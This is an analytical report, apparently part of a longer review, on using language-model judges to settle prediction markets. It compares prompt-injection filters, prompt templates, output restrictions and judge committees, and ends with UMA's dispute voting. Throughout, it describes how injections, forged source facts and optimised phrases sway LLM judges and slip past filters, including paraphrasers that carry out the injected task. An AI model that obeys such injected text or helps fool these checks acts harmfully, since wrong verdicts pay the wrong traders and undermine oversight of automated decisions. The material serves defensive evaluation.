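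Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied prompt-injection detectors that read a model's internal state. A common test of these detectors was very easy, since position in the conversation and text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. On six open models, standard detectors raised false alarms on 41–80% of conversations without an injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 4–27%. With the alarm threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained detectors still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the model, but they were less reliable in applications they had not been trained on.

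### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that a filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly alters 2% of clean cases, and that one case in 1,000 is under attack.

| 100,000 cases | Filter acts | Filter does nothing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 cases that the filter changes, or 4.3%, contain an attack. In general, if p is the share of attacked cases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged case is a real attack is

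pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The filter is worth using only if its alterations prevent more wrong verdicts than they cause. It prevents 90 × s wrong verdicts, where s is the probability that an attack would have succeeded, and causes 1,998 × r, where r is the probability that altering a clean case turns a right verdict into a wrong one. If 30% of attacks would have succeeded, the filter prevents 27 wrong verdicts and does more harm than good when r exceeds 1.4%. An operator who sends flagged cases to a person instead of altering them avoids this damage but has to pay for 2,088 reviews.

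A larger share of the filter's alarms are real where attacks are common. If one case in 20 is under attack, the same filter acts on 4,500 attacks and 1,900 clean cases, so 70% of its alarms are real. This supports stricter filtering on markets with a lot of money at stake than on ordinary ones.

Operators also need a large test to know a filter's false-alarm rate. A filter in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* wrongly dropped 4 of 186 harmless passages (2.2%), so the true rate for such passages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.5%. The passages were chosen to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary pages may well be lower.

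### Rewriting the text or deleting parts of it

An operator can have another model paraphrase each page before the judge reads it. This should stop attacks that rely on an exact string, but the paraphrasing model is also open to injection. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, found that the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task in 82.7% of cases. The final model then looked safe because the command was gone. A judge reading such a paraphrase might receive the trader's preferred answer instead of the article. Even without an injection, paraphrasing can lose a distinction that decides a market, such as the one between "agreed" and "signed".

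PromptArmor asks a language model to find and delete injected content, leaving most of the wording unchanged. Vo and colleagues tested it on their relevance judges. English instructions inserted into passages had raised GPT-OSS-20B's false positive rate from 22% to 69%, and PromptArmor brought it down to 25%. For Qwen3-32B, Russian instructions had raised the rate from 26% to 62%, and PromptArmor reduced it to 28%.

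The filter mostly left repeated search queries in place. When the researchers told it to look for queries, it removed nearly all the exact copies but often missed reworded ones. Natural-looking but irrelevant passages were even harder to filter out. With the filter in place, Qwen3-32B still had false-positive rates of up to 35% on inputs containing them.

PromptArmor also sometimes removed or changed legitimate content in passages with no clear injection. The researchers noticed this when inspecting the output by hand, but they don't report how often it happened. GPT-OSS-20B's false-negative rate was 4–8% after filtering, compared with 3% on the original passages. Lost text could explain the increase, but the evidence is weak because the paper elsewhere gives the original rate as 5%. PromptArmor's success also depends on the test. In two of Datta and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded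 about as often with it as with no defence.

#### Comparing sentences with the task

Datta and colleagues' own method, SONAR, avoids asking a chatbot-style model for help. It uses a smaller model that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the operator's instruction I and each sentence Sᵢ on the page, it calculates

aᵢ = P(I implies Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ)

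cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I)

qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the page's average. A sentence is suspect if its q lies at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average q, or if a separate check finds that it reads like a command. SONAR then deletes the suspect sentences and any neighbours that are closely tied to them. Deleting the neighbours is essential. Without that step, the success of one type of attack rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

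With the full SONAR method, at most 1.9% of the standard attacks succeeded on one set of general tasks with Llama-3-8B. An attack designed to evade SONAR succeeded no more often. On tasks involving program code, 15.0% of attacks succeeded, the lowest rate among the defences compared.

SONAR deletes the most suspicious sentence even when none stands out. On clean inputs, this lowered the share of replies that kept to the user's task by 2.5 to 5.5 points, depending on the model. The harm to an oracle could be much greater, because by design this measure doesn't cover factual correctness, so an answer with the wrong date would still count as a success.

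In the trade market, the instruction is to decide whether both governments signed by 30 June. The agency's sentence about a ceremony on 1 July conflicts with that deadline more directly than anything else on the five pages, so SONAR might delete it, even though it is the one sentence that proves the answer is No. Datta and colleagues did not test judges, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

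#### Greyboxing

GenLayer proposes combining these methods, an approach it calls greyboxing. Each validator, a computer that takes part in the network's decisions, paraphrases the prompt, splits its words into different tokens and checks its perplexity before passing it to a model. The settings should differ between validators. At least three of five validators must confirm a decision, so an attacker has to find text that survives several treatments.

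The reasoning is plausible for optimised strings, which depend on exact wording, but not for a false date, which every faithful paraphrase will preserve. GenLayer's description includes no test results. The measurements by Li, Xu and colleagues cover two of the components, used separately with a single judge, and both lost most of the clean input. These measurements don't establish whether varying the settings adds protection. Testing that would require attacking the same validators with identical settings and again with different ones, and counting the clean cases on which varying the settings makes the validators disagree.

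### False facts and persuasive text

Suppose the trader changes the signing date in the encyclopedia to 29 June and changes nothing else. The edited sentence contains no command for a keyword filter to match or for PromptArmor to remove. Its perplexity is ordinary, and paraphrasing it keeps the changed date. SONAR may even treat the sentence as a good fit because it answers the question.

A filter that reads only the sentence can no more detect a word-for-word forgery than a judge can. The filter needs outside information, such as the page's editing history or another report of the ceremony.

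Persuasive text causes a similar problem. The newspaper's headline about a "sealed" deal is one-sided, but so is much honest journalism, and a filter strict enough to delete it might also delete the ministry's press release. Maloyan concludes that command filters suit attacks that contain commands, and that detecting manipulation through content requires comparing the verdicts of several models. Even the "content" attacks in that research consisted of rare words or relevant-looking text followed by a command, so the filters would probably do worse against persuasion that contains no command.

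### Extracting facts into fixed fields

A stricter design keeps the original pages away from the judge. One model reads each page and fills in a form, and the judge sees only the form. For the trade market, the form might have fields for the publisher, the publication date, whether A and B each signed, and the date of each signature. A program rejects any entry of the wrong type, so an instruction to answer Yes can't get through a field that accepts only dates.

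If the rule is simple, the last step may not need a language model. A program can compare two dates with the deadline, much as UMA's bot uses small programs to settle markets on sports and asset prices.

The model that fills in the form still reads the hostile page. An injection on that page can make it enter 30 June instead of 1 July, and the form accepts either date. The design limits what an attacker can pass on, but the few values it permits are the ones that decide how the market resolves.

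The form's designer also has to know in advance which facts will matter. If A's minister signed "subject to parliamentary approval", the form would show the signature but omit the condition. Keeping the exact source sentence beside each entry would preserve the condition, but the judge would then read some of the page's text again.

### Separating instructions from data

If the judge does read the original text, the prompt can mark where it begins and ends. In the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, marking the text, adding a warning, and repeating the instructions at the end each left attack success within about four points of the undefended rate, a difference small enough to be chance.

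The structured format in the table comes from StruQ, which also trains the model to respect the format. The benchmark used the format without the training, so the format's poor result is not evidence against the full method. Training also has limits. Datta and colleagues re-examined SecAlign, which trains models to ignore instructions in data. Earlier tests had checked only the start of each reply. When Datta and colleagues checked the whole reply, plain injections succeeded 38% of the time, because some models answered the user first and the attacker afterwards. This matters for a judge that writes out its reasons first, because its verdict comes late in the reply.

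#### The wording of the judge's prompt

The rest of the prompt can make a much larger difference. Li, Xu and colleagues compared three widely used prompt templates and one of their own. Each judge had to choose between a good translation and a deliberately poor one with an attack attached. The table shows how often the judge failed to choose the good translation when the attack imitated a completed answer.

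| Judge | Vanilla template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template | The researchers' template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Switching between existing templates changed Llama's failure rate by as much as 73 percentage points. Averaged over three attacks, the rate ranged from 1% with the Arena-Hard template to 43% with the Google Vertex template. These rates include any comparisons the judge would have got wrong without an attack, but a template that causes more of those errors is also worse for the operator.

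The best existing template depended on the judge. Arena-Hard gave Llama and OpenChat the most protection against this attack and gave Mistral the least. Protection also depended on the attack. When the added text imitated the judge's reasoning instead of a completed answer, Mistral failed only 1.7% of the time with Arena-Hard.

The researchers built their template by changing one component of Arena-Hard at a time and keeping the version that best resisted the attack. The template tells the judge to write its own translation first, look for errors and explain its choice before giving it. The paper calls it consistently more robust than the existing templates, but the table doesn't support this for OpenChat, the model they used to develop it. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking has little value today. The useful lesson for an operator is to repeat the attack test after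 any change to the model or the prompt.

### Restricting the answer

The operator can also limit what the judge can output. GenLayer's developer documentation, *Prompt Injection*, recommends strict limits on outputs, simple contract code and a human check before critical actions, but gives no measurements. In the trade market, the program could accept "Yes", "No" and "too early" and discard everything else. An injection could then no longer make the model supply a payment address or trigger a different function of the contract.

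This protects everything except the verdict. The trader wants a Yes, and Yes is on the list.

A short list of allowed answers can also force the judge to give a bad one. If two reliable reports give different dates, a judge that can only answer Yes or No has to pick one, and the operator never learns that the evidence conflicted. Adding "cannot decide" lets the judge report the conflict. But anyone who would profit from a delay could then try to manipulate the judge into choosing that option, so the contract has to specify what happens to the money in the meantime.

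## Combining several judges

An operator can try to filter out bad text before it reaches the judge. Since any single judge will sometimes be wrong, the operator can also ask several, hoping that they won't all make the same mistake.

### Why a majority should help

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right if all three judges are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so

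P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Three independent judges who are each right 82% of the time would produce a correct majority about 91.4% of the time (55.1% with all three right, plus 36.3% with exactly two right), and five would produce one 95.6% of the time. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

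A majority vote among three judges improves on a single judge only when two correct judges outvote a wrong one. The majority can also outvote the only judge that is right. If the judges tend to fail on the same cases, the vote corrects fewer errors, and the gain shrinks or disappears.

### Three models with the same evidence

In May 2026, Kota tested this on the 1,189 questions mentioned earlier, which came from 703 markets on the exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama-3.3-70B and one from OpenAI. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the description of the method and GPT-4o in the results tables, so it is unclear which one was used. For each question, all three models received the same retrieved sources. Each answered Yes or No, with a confidence between 0 and 1 and its reasons.

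Kota combined the answers by simple majority and by a vote weighted by confidence. In a third arrangement, each model read the other two models' anonymized answers and reasons, then answered again before the vote.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
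| Discussion, then majority vote | 76.11% |

The majority vote scored half a point higher than the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have gained about nine points. The correlation between two models' errors (0 if independent, 1 if identical) was 0.53 for the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 for the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

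Kota's figures for unanimous and split votes make it possible to count how many models were wrong on each question.

| Models wrong | Questions expected with independent errors | Questions observed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 656 | 864 |
| 1 | 432 | 122 |
| 2 | 95 | 89 |
| 3 | 7 | 114 |

The majority vote corrected the one model that was wrong on 122 questions and overruled the one model that was right on 89. Each of these questions involves only one of the three models, so the vote's gain over the average model was (122 − 89)/3 = 11 questions. If the models' errors had been independent, the gain would have been 112. On another 114 questions all three models were wrong, so no voting rule could have helped.

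Kota calls the improvement over the best single model significant, but none of the published tests compares a vote with a single model. The tests use McNemar's method, which takes only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong, and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if each system had an equal chance of being the one that was right. Majority vote beat discussion on these questions by 117 to 37, a split too uneven to plausibly attribute to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻¹¹). The weighted vote beat the simple majority by 7 to 1, which is suggestive at most (p = 0.07).

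The published error rates are enough to reconstruct the missing comparison. The majority was right and DeepSeek wrong on about 25 questions, while DeepSeek was right and the majority wrong on about 19. Chance would easily produce this split (p ≈ 0.45). For the weighted vote, even the most favourable assumption about which verdicts the weighting changed gives p = 0.065. Several questions often came from the same market, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest. Voting may help, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

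#### Five kinds of failure

Kota sorts the wrong verdicts into five types and illustrates each of the first four with a question whose correct answer was Yes. All three models answered No to all four questions.

| Failure | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | Would Glen Powell host an episode of season 51 of Saturday Night Live? | Ten sources listed hosts, but none mentioned Powell |
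| Error about time | Would the S&P 500 index rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026? | The sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models took the lack of later data as evidence that the index had not |
| Hallucination | Would the word "Star" appear on a Taylor Swift album? | One model decided that the question was about a performer named Star; the other two reported that the lyrics did not contain the word |
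| Shared bias | Would the first budget reconciliation bill to become law cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid? | The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but the models wanted explicit confirmation that the bill had become law |

The paper doesn't count how many errors belong to each type, and the types overlap. The error on the S&P 500 question, for example, is also a retrieval failure, since no source covered the right period. In at least three of the four examples, a careful reader might have said that the packet did not settle the question. The models could not abstain, and Kota proposes letting them. Abstentions would also make some of the unanimous mistakes visible, because one No and two abstentions look different from three Noes.

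The fifth type, which Kota calls persuasive error propagation, can occur only when the models read each other's arguments.

### When judges discuss the case

In the trade agreement market, a model that correctly answered No might then read another model's argument that the newspaper's 30 June headline proves the deal was done in time. The argument cites a real page with the right date. If the first model is persuaded, it replaces a correct answer with a confident mistake. When models disagree, the evidence often supports two readings, so a well-written argument for the wrong one can be hard to tell from an argument for the right one.

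Kota told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error or had overlooked evidence. The OpenAI model, whose errors least resembled the other models', still changed 26 correct answers during the discussion and corrected 16 wrong ones. DeepSeek did better, changing 3 correct answers and correcting 9 wrong ones.

These changes of mind were too few to explain the poor result, though Kota blames them for it. Across all three models, 88 of 3,567 answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two answers. The discussion arm finished about 80 questions behind the majority vote, so most of that gap must have existed before any model read another's argument. Undoing the revisions puts the models' first-round accuracy at 75–76%, against 81–82% for the same models working alone. The prompts in the paper's appendix differ between the first round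 and the independent vote, although the paper describes the two as identical. The different wording may have caused the drop, but the study didn't test this. A fair comparison would start the vote and the discussion from the same first answers.

The experiment does show that agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence that the judges are right. The models initially disagreed on 187 questions. After discussion, they agreed on 58 of these, and the agreed answer was right 56.9% of the time, barely above the 52.7% accuracy on questions where they still disagreed.

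#### A case where debate helped

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had two models exchange feedback once on judgments that depend on culture. The individual models were more accurate after the exchange than when working alone in 19 of 21 settings, by an average of 7.05%. When a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, acted as adjudicator, the final verdict was more accurate than those of models working alone in 20 of the 21 settings.

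Kota's models also exchanged arguments only once, so the number of rounds can't explain the different outcome. What the models could learn from each other may explain it. All of Kota's models had read the same ten sources, so if the deciding fact was missing from those, no model could supply it. On a question about a local custom, one model may have learned something in training that the other didn't, and its argument then adds new information. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits a result that Kota cites from Du and colleagues, whose three debating models improved from roughly 70% to 95% in arithmetic, where a model can check each step of another's argument.

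The two studies also used different baselines. The cultural study compares a model's judgments after a debate with those it makes alone, while Kota's main comparison is with a vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that simple majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting without discussion raised average accuracy over several benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. The cultural result is therefore good evidence that an exchange can improve a model's judgment, but not that it works better than spending the same money on asking more models independently.

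Giving judges different roles may also help. The 2025 survey *When AIs Judge AIs* describes ChatEval, a 2024 system whose judges debate an answer's quality from different angles, such as factual accuracy and style. ChatEval's scores correlated with human ratings roughly 10–16% better than those of a single judge. Such roles are less useful for an oracle, since every judge has to answer the same factual question.

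### Settling only the clear cases

The votes are more useful for identifying doubtful questions than for correcting mistakes. Kota divided the questions by whether the three models agreed when they answered independently, and by whether their average stated confidence was above the median of 0.91.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three agree | 97.87% of 563 correct | 75.42% of 415 correct |
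| Two against one | 56.52% of 46 correct | 58.18% of 165 correct |

The proposed rule settles a market automatically only if the models are unanimous and confident. It would have settled 47% of the questions, with 97.87% accuracy, and sent the other 626 to people. Settling every unanimous question would cover 82% of all questions but lower the accuracy to 88.34%. When the models disagree, their confidence provides no useful information.

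Under the stricter rule, 12 markets would still have paid the wrong side without human review. Accuracy on new questions could also be lower, because Kota set the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy. An operator who changes a model would have to reset the threshold, since another model may report a confidence of 0.91 much more or less often.

Instead of sending split votes to a person, an operator could try to predict when the minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) had three different models debate questions from six benchmarks and found that the minority was right in about one in four split cases, compared with 89 of 211 (42%) in Kota's experiment. *Minority Sentinel* then trained a small classifier, which is not itself a language model, to spot such cases from the record of the debate. The classifier was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned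 the majority. A language model given the same task found more of the correct minorities but did more harm than good, because it also overturned too many correct majorities.

### How much unanimity proves

More judges might seem to make unanimous verdicts safer. Statisticians have a rough measure of how much more information they provide. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as that of

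n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kota's three models, with an average correlation of 0.6, come to 3/2.2 = 1.4 effective votes. However many judges join, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.7. The measure concerns the precision of an average and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation on the main set of 1,000 items was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors predicted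 about 94% for the panel. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the main set, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible, because the set deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But even on the easiest items, the nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes.

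Better models still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three votes equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own models.

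The errors of frontier judges correlated much less with those of small open models, at only 0.07. A panel of six frontier judges and five small ones reached 3.8 effective votes. But its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models were wrong much more often. On a second collection, where the two groups were closer in skill, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

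A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on a chosen fifth of the pairs, so that the mistakes were concentrated in a group of judges biased by answer order. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel appeared to have 6.0 effective votes instead of 3.4, even though its majority decisions became less reliable. An injection that fools one family of models in a mixed committee might produce a similar pattern.

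### Committees under attack

An attacker facing a committee has to sway a majority of the judges, not just one. Maloyan and Namiot measured how much harder this is with the same four attacks they used to test filters. Their committees combined judges with different architectures and took the majority verdict, or the median if the judges gave scores.

| Judge or committee | Plain instruction | Instruction after rare words | Instruction after relevant-looking text | Optimised attack |
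|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Five models | 18.7% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| Seven models | 12.4% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 19.3% |

Maloyan reports in the thesis that committees of five to seven models lowered the optimised attack's success rate by 47–55 percentage points compared with Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge. The reduction is only 16–24 points compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, which an operator able to run the committee could have used instead. The attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three, which was hardly better than Claude alone.

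The source of the protection is unclear. Voting alone does not explain it, because an attack that fooled each of five judges independently 58.6% of the time, the average for single judges, would fool a majority 66% of the time, just as a jury of poor judges does worse than one poor judge. Maloyan's explanation is that an attack optimised for one model works only partly on the others. The loose definition of success may also contribute, because the median of five scores is harder to shift by two points than a single score.

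The seven-model result has two further problems. The study tested only five models individually and does not name the members of the larger committee. It also required 60% agreement for a decision. Three votes out of five meet that requirement, but four out of seven do not, so a 4–3 vote produced no verdict. If the study counted those cases as failed attacks, part of the improvement from five models to seven comes from the committee deciding less often. That may still be acceptable for an oracle, as long as someone else then decides the case.

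Seven models need about seven times the computation of one, but running them in parallel increased response time by only about 8%. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at roughly half a cent per resolution, so seven such systems would cost about 3.5 cents, which is trivial for a large market. The cost matters more to a school or a platform that judges millions of items.

These attackers were not trying to fool a committee. An attacker who knows the committee's members could optimise a text against all of them at once, or look for wording that works on most models. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Raina and colleagues used small models to find short phrases that reliably raised large judges' scores. Such a phrase would undo much of the benefit of mixing models.

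GenLayer's *Universal Attacks* describes random selection of validators as one defense against this threat, because an attacker can't predict which models will judge a case. Suppose that each validator runs a model chosen independently from a large pool. A text that works on 30% of the pool will fool at least three of five validators 16% of the time. One that works on 60% will do so 68% of the time. Random selection protects against an attack that works on a minority of models but slightly helps one that works on most of them. GenLayer gives no measurements of how often either kind occurs.

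### What has to differ between the judges

Judges can differ in their model, their prompt, the evidence they read and the way software prepares it. Each difference protects against different attacks.

| What differs | What it may stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An injection that works on one family of models | A false page that every judge reads |
| Prompt | An injection that depends on the wording or layout of one prompt | Mistakes that come from the model or the evidence |
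| Evidence source | A false page that only some searches return | A false report that every source has copied |
| Preprocessing | An exact string, or hidden text that one program extracts and another drops | A false date in an ordinary sentence |

Varying the prompt is the easiest way to make judges differ. It may help against injections, since the choice of template made a large difference in the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, but it does little about ordinary mistakes. In the main experiment by Hossain and colleagues, two judges with different prompt styles made errors as correlated as those of two judges with the same style. When Kohli reworded the prompt for all nine judges, the panel still had 2.2 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Asking one model again with the items reordered, as in the batching experiments, provides even less variation.

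The trade agreement market shows why the choice of evidence matters more for an oracle. If a trader adds a hidden instruction to the encyclopedia article, a committee of different models may outvote the one that follows it. If the trader instead changes the signing date to 29 June, every model that relies on the article has a good reason to answer Yes.

If each judge searches separately, some may miss the false page. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 30% chance of finding it, and it convinces every judge that reads it. It then convinces a majority 22% of the time, compared with 30% when all three share one search. This modest improvement disappears if the searches return the same pages, or different pages that copied the same report. Separate searches also cause disagreements even when no page is false, because one judge may find the agency's report of 1 July while another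 finds only the ministry's press release. If the rules name a single source, as they did for the map of Myrnohrad, all the judges must rely on it.

Kota gave all three models the same packet to compare their reasoning, and did not test what happens when someone poisons it. The paper suggests that disagreement could warn of poisoning, since a false page that misleads only two of the models produces a split vote, which the settlement rule sends to a person. But if a better forgery misleads all three, the vote is unanimous, probably with high confidence, and the rule pays out automatically.

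## Challenges, appeals and human review

A committee of models can agree on a wrong answer, and if the contract pays out at once, nobody has time to object. An optimistic oracle delays the payment so that people can challenge the answer. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake and the people who decide the challenge are honest and well informed.

### How UMA handles a challenge

UMA's oracle settles Polymarket's event markets in up to six steps, which Polymarket and UMA describe in their documentation:

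1. Once the outcome seems clear, anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can challenge the answer with a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A first challenge opens a second round with a new proposal. If someone challenges that one too, the question goes to a vote.
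4. For 24 to 48 hours, people post arguments and evidence on Discord, a chat platform.
5. Holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote. They must have *staked* their tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit, and each vote counts in proportion to the stake. Voters submit their choices in secret on one day and reveal them on the next.
6. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it. Everyone who voted differently, or not at all, loses part of their stake to the winning side.

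UMA's oracle takes about two hours to settle an undisputed answer and four to six days to settle a disputed one. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests never reach a vote.

Suppose a trader proposes Yes in the trade agreement market at 8 p.m. on 30 June, citing the newspaper's headline. The challenge period ends at 10 p.m., hours before the ceremony and the news agency's report. A challenger wouldn't have to prove that the answer is No, because voters can also decide that a proposal came too early. But someone has to notice the proposal within two hours. The short period also helps anyone who plants evidence, since a forged page only has to stay online until the period ends.

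The bonds discourage careless challenges, but they also discourage some good ones. Under the split in an older version of Polymarket's documentation, the winner of a dispute gets half the loser's bond. A challenger who wins with probability p therefore gains $375 or loses $750, for an average of

375p − 750(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. Someone with no bet on the market has little reason to challenge an answer that is merely doubtful, so most challenges in close cases will probably come from traders who want a particular result.

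UMA's *DVM 2.0* sets a small penalty for voters, 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote, so a voter with $1 million staked loses $1,000 each time. A vote counts as wrong if it differs from the winning answer, even if it is factually correct. The system relies on each voter expecting the others to vote for the truth, and secret voting is meant to prevent voters from copying each other. A voter who expects the majority to choose a false answer has a financial reason to vote for that answer too.

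UMA's main deterrent against a corrupt majority is the price of its token. Withdrawing a stake takes a week, and UMA expects the token to lose much of its value in that time if voters visibly falsify a result. This loss doesn't depend on how much the attackers won, so it may not deter them when the bets are large enough.

If no answer gets 65%, or fewer than 5 million tokens take part, the vote moves to the next round. After four such failures, the rules set when the system launched in 2023 allow the question to be deleted. A group with more than 35% of the stake can therefore block every decision, but it needs 65% to force a wrong one by itself.

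Polymarket may rely less on UMA in future. It already settles bets on short-term price movements by comparing two average prices from Chainlink, without a challenge period. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), its next set of contracts can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, and is tentatively due to be used for new markets from 2 November 2026. Such a contract could in principle take its first answer from a language model and reserve the vote for challenges.

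### A captured vote and an unclear rule

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Someone proposed Yes anyway, others challenged it, and the voters chose Yes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues from this case that clear public evidence does not protect a market if the voters can profit from ignoring it.

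Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that one participant used 25% of the voting power. Gensyn writes that this holder forced the result, but UMA requires 65%, so other voters must have supported Yes as well. They may have had bets of their own or followed the large holder to avoid the penalty.

The market on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit covered 22 May to 30 June 2025. During that time, he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues report that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces did not match. People challenged proposals of both Yes and No, and the vote ended in No. Gensyn reports that one argument for No was an earlier decision that a similar outfit was not a suit. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, denied that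 anyone had manipulated the vote.

We can separate the two problems by asking how an honest voter with all the evidence would have answered. In the minerals market, that voter would have said there was no deal yet, so better voters or heavier penalties could have fixed the vote. In the suit market, honest voters who had seen the same photographs could still disagree about what counts as a suit. The word had to be defined before anyone placed a bet, and replacing the voters with a language model would only have added another opinion about what it meant.

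An unclear rule can also make it impossible to tell from the result alone whether voters' bets influenced it. A voter who had bet on No in the suit market could give respectable reasons for voting No.

A similar dispute arose in 2026 in the MicroStrategy market. The company, now called Strategy, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but only disclosed the sale on 1 June, a day after the market's deadline. The answer therefore depended on whether the date of the sale or the date of the announcement counted. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note that later confirmation did not qualify, and the vote upheld No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. UMA's voters are supposed to consider such notes, so this late addition to the context may have largely decided the case. The trade agreement market would have the same ambiguity if the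 ministers signed on 30 June and announced it the next morning.

A much larger dispute followed in June, when traders disagreed over whether an interim deal with Iran met a requirement of "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

### Voters who have bet on the outcome

In spring 2026, The Wall Street Journal compared UMA's voting records with Polymarket trading data. It linked at least 60% of the voters active over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly a fifth of the total, at least one voter had bet on the outcome.

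Voting power is also concentrated. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold cryptocurrency) cast more than half the votes. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that nine wallets cast roughly half of all votes in Polymarket's disputes over three years. The number of people behind these wallets could be lower, because one person can own several wallets, or higher, because some wallets pool the tokens of many holders.

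Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote, but those contracts can be very large. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* counted 230 disputed contracts in April 2026 with more than $1 billion in trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier.

James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money. His statement is hard to reconcile with the minerals market, which Polymarket described at the time as a governance attack, according to a headline that Liu and colleagues cite. Losing traders do have a reason to complain, however, and the Journal's figures count conflicts of interest, not wrong decisions. A stronger test would compare voters with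 and without bets in the same disputes and measure how much more often those with bets supported the side that paid them.

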